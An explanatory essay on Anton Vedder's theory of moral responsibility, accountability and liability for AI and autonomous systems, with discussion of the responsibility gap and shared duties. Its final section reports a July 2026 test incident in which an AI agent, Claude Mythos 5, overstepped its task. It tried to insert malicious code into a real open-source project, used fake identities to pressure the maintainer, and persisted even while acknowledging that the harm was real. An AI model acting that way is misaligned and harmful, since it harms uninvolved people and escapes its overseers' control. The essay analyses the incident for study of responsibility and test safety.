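# Anton Vedder on moral and legal responsibility for AI and autonomous systems

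## Anton Vedder's work and the terms he uses

Anton Vedder is an ethicist and professor of IT law who has written since the late 1990s about responsibility for the effects of information technology on people. His early subjects were data mining, internet providers and communication networks. In 2017 and 2018, after joining the Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP) at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, he turned to the accountability of those who use algorithms and machine learning.

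Responsibility for harm caused by computer systems is hard to assign, partly because so many people are involved in building and using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the classic example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients. Over two years in the 1980s, it massively overdosed six people and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, the interface was bad, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Systems that act with some autonomy may also create a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and nobody can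 fairly be held responsible.

### From Tilburg to Leuven

When Vedder published *Accountability of Internet Access and Service Providers* in 2001, he was a senior research fellow in ethics and law at the law faculty of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He listed his interests as moral epistemology (how people can know or justify moral claims), the ethics of information technology, and globalisation. In 2009 he was still at Tilburg, in its institute for law, technology and society.

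Vedder joined CiTiP, a centre in Leuven's law faculty, on 1 July 2014, according to researchportal.be's *Anton Vedder*. The entry is undated but lists him as still a member. The centre has more than 80 researchers, according to AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*. By 2018 Vedder was professor of IT law, a member of the centre's board and director of a master's programme in intellectual property and ICT law. He may no longer be director, since JUS's undated profile *Thomas Margoni* names Margoni as director of Leuven's IP and IT law programme.

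Vedder sets out his views on responsibility mainly in four texts. The 2001 paper is about what kind of moral responsibility, if any, internet providers could have for racist, slanderous or otherwise harmful material that other people put online. In *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2009), Vedder and Custers use the example of ultrafast optical communication networks to ask at what stage of a technology's development somebody should look for its drawbacks, and who should then deal with them. In *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment* (2017), Vedder and Naudts ask what form accountability can take when algorithms are very complicated and their results affect people whose data were not used as input. In *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems* (2018), Vedder asks which problems of machine learning data protection law and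 transparency cannot solve.

The 2001 and 2009 texts predate Vedder's time at CiTiP and do not discuss AI, though it may well be reasonable to apply their arguments to it. The 2017 and 2018 texts discuss one kind of AI, software that finds patterns in large data sets and uses them to sort people, for instance for credit or jobs. Neither discusses chatbots or AI agents. The move to Leuven was less of a break in his work than it may seem from the dates, because the account of group profiles in both later texts draws on an article about data mining that he published in 1999.

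Some works listed under Vedder's name look like doctoral theses he supervised, which would make them poor evidence of his own views. researchportal.be credits him alone with *Influenceable Autonomy and Predictable Freedom in the IoE* and *Surveillance risks in IoT applied to Smart Cities*, both from 2023. However, its list of projects includes the same two titles, each running from 7 November 2019 to March 2023, and a joint doctorate programme on the "Internet of Everything". *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?*, a 2023 work on equality and algorithmic decisions, would otherwise be an obvious source for his opinions, but it also looks like a thesis he supervised. researchportal.be names Laurens Naudts first, followed by Vedder and Stefan Sottiaux, and the work matches a project that ran from December 2017 to January 2023.

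### An invented case

An invented example helps keep the vocabulary of responsibility straight. A software firm sells a program that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency. The firm has tested it on past admissions and found it about as good as experienced staff. A hospital buys the program and tells its nurses to follow the ranking unless they see a clear reason not to. One evening a man who is having a heart attack comes in with jaw pain and nausea but no chest pain, and the program puts him near the bottom of the list. The nurse has thirty people waiting and sees no clear reason to overrule it. A doctor reaches the man three hours later, and his heart never fully recovers.

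The firm is the designer, the hospital is the deployer and the nurse is the user. The man's family will probably want to know who is to blame, who must explain what happened and who must pay. They may simply demand that somebody take responsibility, and may be surprised that the three questions have different answers.

### Who is to blame?

Blame is a matter of moral responsibility, a term Vedder uses in two senses. Prospective responsibility is a duty to do or prevent something in the future. The nurse had a duty from the start of her shift to get urgent patients to a doctor quickly. Retrospective responsibility means that others may rightly hold someone answerable for an act or its consequences after the event. Whether the nurse also has this second kind of responsibility depends, in Vedder's account, on three conditions.

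Vedder requires a causal link between the person and the harm, but the link can be indirect. The person's actions need not be necessary or sufficient for the result, as long as they contributed to it in some way. The nurse meets this condition, as do the managers who bought the program and the engineers who wrote it.

The person must also have acted, or failed to act, intentionally. Vedder requires much less than a wish to do harm, so someone who meant well can still meet this condition. Nor does he accept "voluntary ignorance" about the consequences as an excuse.

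The correction is needed because Vedder's sentence, taken literally, would excuse people who choose not to know. He goes on to ask whether the person was negligent and whether others had kept the person ignorant, so he presumably means that ignorance excuses only those who did not choose it. The nurse did not know that the man was having a heart attack, and she had not avoided finding out.

The last condition is that, at the time of the act, the person had an obligation not to do it, or not to do it in that way. Without such an obligation, the act is morally indifferent and the person has nothing to answer for. A person can therefore have retrospective responsibility only for something about which they had prospective responsibility.

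The nurse therefore meets the causal condition and had a relevant duty, but her ignorance excuses her without removing the duty. Vedder holds that a duty can stand even when the person who seemed to have it cannot fulfil it, and that it may then fall to someone else. He also allows for tragic cases in which the duty applies and everyone has an excuse. The invented case, as told so far, could be one of them, because the firm tested its program and the hospital had no reason to distrust it.

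Now suppose that a month earlier the firm had sent the hospital's head of emergency care a warning that the program ranks heart attacks without chest pain too low. She guessed that the message would oblige her to switch the program off, so she left it unopened. She knew no more than the nurse did, but she can be blamed because she chose not to know. For Vedder, how much blame a person deserves depends on what they knew and wanted, whether they were negligent, how much they contributed to the harm and how serious it was. He offers no formula for combining these factors.

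His conditions differ slightly from the usual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a causal connection, knowledge of the possible consequences and the freedom to choose. Vedder's list includes a duty instead of freedom. This matters for the nurse, who was working under instructions and had thirty people waiting. Such pressure could count against holding her responsible at all under the encyclopedia's conditions, but under Vedder's it has to be considered separately, most naturally as a circumstance that reduces her blame.

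### Who must explain?

The hospital owes the man an explanation whether or not anybody there did wrong. This is a matter of accountability, which Vedder and Naudts define as the ability to give good reasons that explain and justify one's actions, decisions and policies to a forum. The forum is the people or organisations owed the account. In the invented case, it could include the patient, the hospital's board and a health inspectorate, and each would want a somewhat different account.

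Vedder and Naudts's use of the word "ability" is unusual. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defines accountability as one party's obligation to justify its conduct to another, with a possible sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. The hospital can say why it bought the program and what it told its nurses, but it probably cannot say why jaw pain and nausea produced a low ranking. This makes it only partly accountable by Vedder and Naudts's definition. It is still accountable by Binns's, because it owes the explanation and may face a sanction for failing to give one.

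Vedder and Naudts' definition usefully draws attention to what an organisation must have in place before anything goes wrong, such as records and people who understand the system. Its weakness is that an organisation could have the ability and still keep quiet. A working arrangement needs both the duty and the means to fulfil it, and they discuss legal duties at length even though their definition leaves them out.

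The firm may hold the rest of the explanation. Vedder and Naudts describe a similar difficulty with algorithms that build on one another's results, where the person accountable for the later decision may know nothing about how the earlier one was made. Asking the designer does not always help, since Vedder and Naudts think an algorithm can be too complex for even its designer to understand.

"Accountability" has a different meaning in the 2001 paper than in the 2017 article. The word is in the 2001 paper's title, but there it means roughly moral responsibility, and the argument does not use the idea of giving reasons to a forum.

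### Who must pay?

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It often depends on fault, which in law means, roughly, that someone caused harm deliberately or took less care than the law requires. Fault is close to what Vedder calls guilt, but one can exist without the other. Guilt, for him, has to do with the identity and character of the person who acted. A court can find fault by comparing conduct with a standard of care, without considering character, so a well-meaning and conscientious person may still be at fault.

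In the first version of the invented case, nobody was careless, so if the law requires fault, nobody owes the man anything and he bears the loss himself. Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault. If the law makes the firm strictly liable for harm caused by defects in its program, and the low ranking counts as a defect, the firm must pay no matter how carefully it tested the program.

Vedder writes that a causal relationship between the agent and the harm "need not be substantiated" to assign strict liability. That goes further than the ordinary legal meaning, in which the claimant doesn't have to prove fault but usually still has to connect the harm with the defendant's product or activity. Under the ordinary meaning, the man would still have to show that the ranking delayed his treatment and that the delay damaged his heart.

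The discrepancy affects how one reads Vedder's 2001 paper, which proposes that internet providers have a moral responsibility similar to strict liability. He says his version differs from the legal idea in keeping a causal link. Strict liability as ordinarily understood also keeps that link, so his proposal is closer to existing law than he suggests.

In the first version of the story, nobody is to blame, but the hospital must explain what happened and, under a strict liability rule, the firm must pay compensation. In the version with the unopened warning, the head of emergency care is to blame. The hospital must still explain what happened, and the firm may still have to pay, although the man might now have a claim against the hospital as well.

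The case also raises three questions that cannot be answered by defining terms, and Vedder has taken a position on each. Can an organisation such as the hospital or the firm be morally responsible without guilt in the usual sense? How should designers, deployers and users divide responsibility for a technology? What should regulators require of those who use algorithms?

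## Responsibility without guilt and the responsibility gap

In the first version of the hospital case, nobody deserved blame. Some philosophers think that machines that learn will make such cases common. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible for behaviour outside the specification. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

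A learning machine upsets this division because no manual can state exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system in a tall office building that adapts to the traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting at considerable cost. By then the lifts are running on settings that the manufacturer never chose. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but the system has to make errors while it learns. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible for those errors. Since he also thinks that society cannot do without such machines, he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

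An obvious reply is that the manufacturer may know how often its lifts fail, even if it cannot say when. Much of Matthias's argument depends on his answer, given in a footnote, that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and therefore doesn't help to assign responsibility.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reasoned similarly about autonomous weapons. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, because a machine that learns from experience can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Otherwise, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But Sparrow thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair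 once the weapon really chooses its own targets. He also thinks nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow's practical conclusion differs from Matthias's. He holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, so using autonomous weapons would be wrong. His argument is weak because the officer still controls whether to launch the weapon, even without controlling its choice of target. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be responsible themselves. The comparison may count against him, since Lauwaert and Oimann use the same example in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) and expect most people to blame the officer who enlisted the child.

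### Vedder's argument about internet providers

Vedder's paper appeared three years before Matthias's. The internet providers he wrote about had an excuse much like the lift manufacturer's, since they could not check everything that passed through their systems. The paper is not about machines that learn, and Vedder does not make the comparison himself, but his answer to the providers seems to apply at least in part to the makers of such machines.

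Vedder sets three conditions for retrospective responsibility: a causal contribution, no voluntary ignorance and a duty that applied at the time. The duty matters most. Any harmful event has countless causes, and one can't tell which of them matter without knowing what somebody was supposed to do. For Vedder, the duty and the harm at stake also affect how close the causal link must be and how much the person must have known or intended. Retrospective responsibility therefore presupposes prospective responsibility.

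Vedder derives such a duty by reversing the usual philosophical principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He argues that sometimes "can implies ought". Being able to prevent considerable harm without significant risk, cost or burden is enough to create a duty to do so. A passer-by who sees smoke coming from a neighbour's window ought to ring the fire brigade simply because she can, and the duty is weightier if nobody else is around.

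The people who write racist or slanderous material have the first duty not to publish it. Vedder argues that since they ignore that duty, only the providers can still keep the material off the internet. He attributes the providers' inability to check everything largely to limits of technology and money. He also points out that society holds broadcasters to minimum standards even for programmes that others produce. The internet has also removed barriers, such as a trip to a bookshop, that once made offensive material harder to get.

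Vedder's argument is incomplete because the duty arises only if the cost of prevention is low, and he never shows that it was. He says that cost deserves less weight than people usually give it, but that hardly meets the condition. In a footnote he also sets aside objections to provider responsibility based on freedom of information and privacy, though he concedes that they are largely defensible. He says at one point that providers have "weighty duties", but he concludes more cautiously that if they are morally responsible, their responsibility will resemble strict liability, because its main purpose is to prevent harm or compensate for it, and guilt is secondary.

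The principle that "can implies ought" is still useful against Matthias. The lift manufacturer could not have predicted that particular half-hour wait, but it could perhaps have capped waiting times or fitted an alarm that summons a technician. If either was cheap and the likely harm considerable, the manufacturer had a duty to do it. Matthias looks for control at the moment the machine goes wrong, when there may well be none, and pays too little attention to what people could have done earlier. But where no cheap safeguard exists, the principle does not establish a duty.

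### Does strict liability belong only to the law?

Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of computing, had already considered strict liability in her 1994 textbook *Computer Ethics*. According to Vedder, she thought it was the only suitable concept for judging organisations that ran electronic message boards, but that it was exclusively a legal matter. She also opposed applying it to them, because it could conflict with freedom of information. Vedder accepts this objection in many specific cases, but he rejects her strict separation of law from morality, which he thinks leaves her with nothing to say about the providers' moral responsibilities.

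Johnson and Vedder also seem to have had different businesses in mind. Johnson's 2001 edition likens providers to telephone companies, according to a student's summary in Pecorino's online course *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*. Vedder compared them to broadcasters, and in the abstract of a companion paper, *Fading Barriers to Potentially Harmful Information*, he rejects an analogy with transport companies. A broadcaster is expected to know what it broadcasts, while a telephone company is expected not to listen in on calls. The providers of 2001 were somewhere in between. A company that sells a learning machine is much less like a telephone company than they were, because it made the thing that causes the harm.

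Everyday morality contains something similar to strict liability. A guest who breaks a vase without being careless has done nothing wrong, but would normally still apologise and offer to replace it. This counts against what is probably the best argument for keeping strict liability out of morality, which is that moral responsibility seems to imply criticism, while a court can order a blameless firm to pay without criticising it.

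Johnson's later work is closer to Vedder's position. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) answers Matthias and Sparrow by arguing that people can decide to use machines they cannot control without also deciding that nobody is responsible for them. She mentions strict liability as an obvious case of responsibility without control, and thinks that holding humans responsible keeps developers under pressure to make their products safe. Any responsibility gap that appears will therefore result from human choices.

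This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the gap is inevitable, but a weaker one to Matthias, who could agree that a society can make manufacturers responsible and still insist that doing so would be unjust.

### Profit, many actors and the Kantian objection

The most serious objection Vedder considers also concerns injustice, but he first answers two easier ones. One is that providers are businesses, whose managers have no special competence in moral matters and owe their shareholders a profit. People often cite the economist Milton Friedman for this view. Vedder answers that Friedman only wanted to free companies from duties of charity, such as paying for schools, and still expected them to avoid and prevent harm. Recognising clear cases of harmful material takes little expertise, and making money by putting people at risk is one more reason to hold a firm responsible.

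The point about expertise applies only partly to AI. Anyone can see that putting a man with a heart attack at the bottom of the list is dangerous, but it takes skill and money to discover in advance that a program will do this.

The number of actors raises a further difficulty, because a provider is an organisation, depends on other providers, and carries material from a vast number of people. Vedder replies that philosophers have defended collective responsibility, some by comparing an organisation's decision procedures with a person's and others by pointing to the good effects of holding organisations responsible. He adds that people blame organisations all the time and that organisations learn from it. He suggests that perhaps we should simply admit that their responsibility differs somewhat from that of individuals. This is the core of his answer to whether an organisation can be responsible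 without guilt in the usual sense.

He offers no evidence that organisations learn from blame, and a firm may just as easily respond to it by strengthening its legal defence. He also answers only half of the objection, because he explains how one organisation can be responsible but not how several can be responsible together. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the ship's design was poor. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was to work out how much each of them was, whereas in a true responsibility gap no one would be responsible.

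Vedder himself finds the objection from Kantian ethics, which centres on the autonomy and dignity of persons, most appealing. On this view, blame should respond to what someone did and what it reveals about their character. If society blames a provider mainly to prevent future harm, it uses blame as an instrument and fails to show the respect it owes even to wrongdoers.

Vedder has three replies. First, he requires a causal link, so the burden falls only on those who contributed to the harm, and they can learn from it. Second, the traditional view already considers consequences, since the seriousness of the harm affects how much causation and intention that view requires. Third, most people, when asked why they hold one another responsible, mention results such as deterrence.

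The appeal to what most people say is weak. A country may set up criminal courts to deter crime, but that doesn't entitle the courts to convict the innocent. Similarly, people can value blame for its effects and still believe that each person they blame must deserve it. The causal link doesn't answer the objection either, because someone can contribute to harm, as the nurse did, without deserving blame for it. The proposal probably survives because a demand for compensation or better safeguards need not express blame, so it need not treat anyone as guilty. But then Vedder's theory is about what people owe after contributing to harm, and it leaves the theory of blame largely unchanged.

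### How strict is Vedder's proposal?

Vedder's proposal is less strict than its legal model, strict liability. Strict liability, such as product liability, also keeps the causal link, but Vedder says his proposal does not completely abandon the condition about intention. A manufacturer that took every precaution and had no idea of the danger might still have to pay under strict liability, but it would be excused under Vedder's conditions.

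This limits how far Vedder's account can close the responsibility gap. The account does narrow the gap, because people who avoid finding out about a danger lose their excuse, and firms acquire duties to prevent harm that they might otherwise have treated as somebody else's concern. But Vedder's tragic cases remain. If the lift manufacturer caps waiting times, fits the alarms and tests everything, and the lifts still fail in a way nobody had reason to consider, Matthias would call that a responsibility gap, and it is hard to see how Vedder could disagree.

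### Two recent replies to the gap

Friedman (2024), in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist without much concern, and those who worry about them. Lauwaert and Oimann belong partly to each of the first two groups. They define moral responsibility as being a fair candidate for reactions such as punishment or praise, and hold that it requires a causal role, a considered decision and relevant knowledge. They deny that a person must also keep control of events after setting them in motion.

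Lauwaert and Oimann's main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control of the car at that moment, but knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive. They apply the same reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car, who doesn't know when or where an accident will happen, but knows, or ought to know, that such cars can hit cyclists. They accept that a responsibility gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable.

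They add that even a real gap need not be a moral disaster. Even when there is nobody to blame or punish, a programmer may be able to repair the system, and a funeral can honour the victim's dignity. A bereaved family might accept both points and still want someone to explain what happened.

Maximilian Kiener builds his theory around that explanation in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) and develops the theory further in his book *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, by bad luck, hits and kills a child. Kiener calls the driver strictly morally answerable because he caused the harm and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver need not have been at fault or have foreseen the harm. The child's parents are entitled to an answer from him, even if all he can say is that he did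 his best and failed.

Kiener's argument for strict answerability borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't, the reason remains, and he should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Likewise, according to Kiener, the driver's obligation to avoid accidents leaves him with something to do after one has happened. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect the child's family. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, and presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what such a driver owes.

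With AI, the same conditions make a great many people answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software speeds up a self-driving car when the fog seems to clear, and the owner has fitted tyres with less grip on wet roads. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. The engineer and the owner are both answerable for the whole crash, though one may have a stronger obligation to answer than the other. Kiener therefore speaks of "responsibility abundance" and thinks the real difficulty is practical, because there are too many people to question and it would be arbitrary to pick a few.

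Kiener and Vedder both require a causal contribution and a prior duty, and both look to the law for ideas about morality. But Kiener drops the condition about knowledge and intention, which he can do because he asks only for an answer. He distinguishes his idea from strict liability, since someone who is answerable can still escape blame by showing that they took due care. In the first version of the hospital case, Vedder's conditions excuse everyone, whereas Kiener's make the nurse, the hospital and the firm all answerable to the patient. The hospital has to acknowledge its part and describe the care it took, which it can do without knowing why the program ranked him so low.

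Whether this closes the gap depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Matthias begins his article with two meanings of the word. A responsible person is either someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or someone whom others may rightly resent or praise. Kiener's account provides responsibility in the first sense but not the blame involved in the second. He replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, defenders of the gap must explain why blame is also needed when those answers reveal no fault.

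Sparrow has an explanation, at least for war. He agrees that grieving relatives are entitled to an answer, but he also wants it to be possible to prosecute war crimes, because he expects armies to behave much worse otherwise.

### How much must a person foresee?

The main disagreement is whether it is fair to blame someone who foresaw the kind of harm but not the particular harm. Matthias says no when he dismisses statistical knowledge, and Lauwaert and Oimann say yes. Vedder doesn't address the question directly, but since his minimum requirement is only that the person was not voluntarily ignorant, he is probably closer to Lauwaert and Oimann.

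Matthias requires too much foresight for blame. A drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian she will hit, or whether she will hit anyone, but nobody accepts this as an excuse. If the firm in the hospital case had known that its program missed one heart attack in five and had kept this from its customers, it would be to blame for the next missed heart attack, even though it couldn't have known who the patient would be.

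But Lauwaert and Oimann require too little for blame. Foreseeing a kind of harm makes someone blameworthy only if taking the risk was unreasonable, given its size, the benefits and the available precautions. Every driver knows that cars can kill cyclists, yet people don't normally blame a careful driver for an unavoidable collision. The driver with epilepsy is different because the risk was unreasonable. A self-driving car might be safer than its owner's driving, and using it could then be the more responsible choice. Many supposed responsibility gaps are therefore either cases of negligence or ordinary accidents.

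One difficult case is Matthias's imagined robot dog, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Anyone could have foreseen that a moving robot might bump into a child, but hardly anyone would have foreseen that it would teach itself to gallop. None of these philosophers offers a rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

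## Dividing responsibility among designers, deployers and users

If the hospital in the invented case discovers that its program ranks some heart attacks too low, it can warn its nurses or stop using the program. Only the firm can change how the program ranks patients, and it could have done so most cheaply before selling any copies. Many writers on the ethics of technology therefore want engineers to deal with ethical problems while designing the product.

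The best-known version of this idea is value-sensitive design, which the American researcher Batya Friedman and colleagues developed. Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe the method in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006). Designers work out whom a system will affect, including people who will never use it, and which of their values are at stake. They then study how those people respond, and adjust the technology accordingly. In one example, a large screen gives staff in windowless offices a live view of a nearby plaza. The camera films everybody who crosses the plaza, so the researchers asked those people for their opinions as well as the staff.

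It is cheaper to change where a camera will point before installing it. Early choices also bind everyone who comes later, as one of Vedder and Custers' own recommendations shows, although they criticise the focus on design. They recommend that fast wireless networks encrypt messages, but weakly enough for the authorities to read them when the law allows tapping, and they suggest that a "trapdoor" might help. A criminal who learns to use the trapdoor can then read the messages too, and a user who dislikes it can do very little about it.

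Designers often don't know what to change. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

### Three stages and two kinds of duty

Vedder and Custers distinguish three stages: research and development, production, and introduction into the market and society. They want people to look for problems at all three, because nobody can know every drawback at the first stage. They accept that attention to design helps correct the common view that technology is morally neutral, but they object that it distracts from the later stages and from everyone except the engineers.

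Their subject, ultrafast optical networks, illustrates the point. They worry that once most customers are online, shops and bank branches will close, and people without the money or skill to use the network will lose access to basic services. An engineer building a faster optical switch can hardly be expected to notice this problem, and a better switch could not solve it. They suggest remedies such as free access in libraries, lessons for those who need them and a way to file tax returns on paper.

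Few of the people involved can both see a problem and solve it. Engineers have little influence over how a product reaches the market, and users have little influence over how engineers develop it. Vedder and Custers separate the duty to identify a risk from the duty to act on it. They assign the duty to identify risks according to people's expertise and knowledge of what society needs, and the duty to act according to people's power. An engineer may have a duty to notice that making a device will damage the environment without having a duty to solve the problem. If the engineer tells an environmental NGO, the NGO may have the duty to act because it is much better placed to do so.

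The example depends on the engineer telling the NGO. Vedder and Custers recommend communication between all the parties at every stage, but they don't make it a separate duty, though it probably should be. In the second version of the hospital case, the firm identified the flaw and the head of emergency care had the power to switch the program off. The harm happened because she never opened the firm's message. A firm that knows its program is missing heart attacks should check that somebody has read the warning, and contact somebody else if nobody has.

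In the weapons industry, manufacturers usually say that whoever fires a weapon is responsible, while victims reply that nobody could have fired it if the manufacturer hadn't made it. Vedder and Custers side partly with the victims. A company that produces weapons on a large scale must assume that somebody will eventually use them, so it cannot leave all the responsibility to the users. Whether or not a machine acts autonomously, Vedder and Custers would rather have overlapping responsibilities than gaps, where nobody is responsible for part of the process.

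This argument is too broad if it rests only on the certainty that the weapons will be used, because a company that makes millions of kitchen knives can also be sure that somebody will stab someone with one. Weapons differ from knives in how much harm they do, what else they are good for and what precautions the manufacturer could take, such as refusing certain buyers.

Users also have duties under this scheme, in proportion to what they know and can do, and this depends partly on how free their choices are. Gartner (2023), in *Influenceable Autonomy and Predictable Freedom in the IoE*, examines how information technology can limit people's autonomy. This is Gartner's doctoral thesis, and Vedder was one of three supervisors, so it is evidence of Gartner's views and not of Vedder's. Gartner divides autonomy into internal, relational and informational autonomy, because people who complain about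 losing autonomy often mean different things.

The idea fits easily into Vedder and Custers' scheme. Suppose the hospital's program let the nurse overrule a ranking only after she had typed a long justification. With thirty people waiting, she would rarely overrule one. She would have less power to act on her doubts, and more of the duty would fall on whoever chose that requirement.

### Can everyone's duty become nobody's?

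The main objection to shared duties is that each person may leave the work to the others. Psychologists have good evidence that people do this. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what they took to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Vedder's earlier principle that "can implies ought" may encourage this behaviour, since he thinks the duty to help is weightier when nobody else is around.

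Vedder and Custers reply that one party's duty does not exempt another. An engineer who works on a small part of a device may feel that its social effects are a matter for consumer organisations or the government, but the engineer's expertise is still relevant, so the duty remains. This is right as a moral claim, but it hardly answers the objection. Darley and Latané's students could all have agreed they had a duty to help and still assumed somebody else had already done so.

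A better reply is that the duties differ. The students all had the same duty, whereas an engineer, an NGO and a ministry have different knowledge and abilities, so none of them can easily assume that another has done its part. But this reply fails where duties overlap, and Vedder and Custers recommend that they overlap.

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to state each duty precisely. It puts claims about responsibility in the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, a person or an institution. "Responsible" may mean that the actor was a cause of the event, had a task or duty that came with a role, is liable to a legal sanction, or is morally responsible. The paper also shows how to diagram these claims, and illustrates the method with an invented fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one.

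Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot have moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Institutions can have both kinds of duty. The framework is meant partly to expose where some actors are given too much responsibility and where others are allowed to evade it.

Nearly everything Vedder and Custers discuss belongs to the second of the four senses, duties that come with a role. Porter and colleagues add the requirement to name a particular occurrence. The firm and the hospital can both relax if told that they "share responsibility for the program." It is much harder for them to ignore "the firm had a duty to test the program on patients without chest pain" and "the hospital had a duty to read the firm's warnings." The method works less well for risks that nobody has thought of, since nobody will include them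 in the diagram.

Neither scheme determines how much each party should pay. Vedder and Custers don't discuss shares. Porter and colleagues count an actor as a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the event. By this test, the firm that wrote the program and the hospital that told its nurses to follow it both helped cause the man's injury. But Porter and colleagues deliberately avoid asking which cause was most important, so their test can't be used to divide payment between the firm and the hospital.

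### The July 2026 test

A test that went wrong in July 2026 shows both the value and the danger of overlapping duties. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set AI agents a security challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people and organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, was causally responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

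Vedder and Custers wrote about optical networks seventeen years earlier and did not consider this case, so the following application of their scheme is not their own view. Anthropic was the designer. AISI was the deployer because it put the model into service for the test, and nobody else was using it.

Both AISI and Anthropic had a duty to identify the risk. AISI exists to discover dangerous behaviour in AI models, and it did discover this behaviour, but Anthropic knows how it trained the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suspect that training had favoured completing the task, but as AISI researchers they lacked the information about Anthropic's methods they needed to be confident.

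Järviniemi and colleagues have stronger evidence that something was wrong with the model itself. In simulated replays of the incident, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even though it often answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Two later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never did. Anthropic may have corrected the fault, but the later models also recognised much more often that they were in a test of this kind, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

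The duty to act before the test fell mainly on AISI. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI says this was common practice, but admits that it accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI could have taken better precautions, because it already used finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations.

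AISI's account supports the objection to shared duties. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the open internet because, it explains, such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is training to behave as intended. The tester was therefore relying on the developer's precautions, while the developer, whose filters were off, was relying on the tester to contain the model. Each had some reason to trust the other, but neither the training nor the containment was enough.

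AISI (2026), in its October report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, accepts that failures in the model contributed but insists that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". A similar rule is useful wherever duties overlap. Each party should carry out its own duty as though the others might fail in theirs, so that the overlap provides a second safeguard and nobody can treat it as a reason to do less.

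In July the last line of defence was people who had no part in the test. They included the maintainer and a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. GitHub, which hosted the project, later helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had approached. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

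By Vedder and Custers' criteria, the maintainer had a duty to recognise and reject bad code because the maintainer had the expertise and power to do so. Up to a point this is reasonable, since anyone who maintains public software should check what strangers send. But the maintainer did not create this risk or stand to gain from the test. If duties depended only on ability, careless organisations could pass work to competent outsiders. The 2009 scheme needs the additional principle that whoever creates a risk should bear more of the duty to control it.

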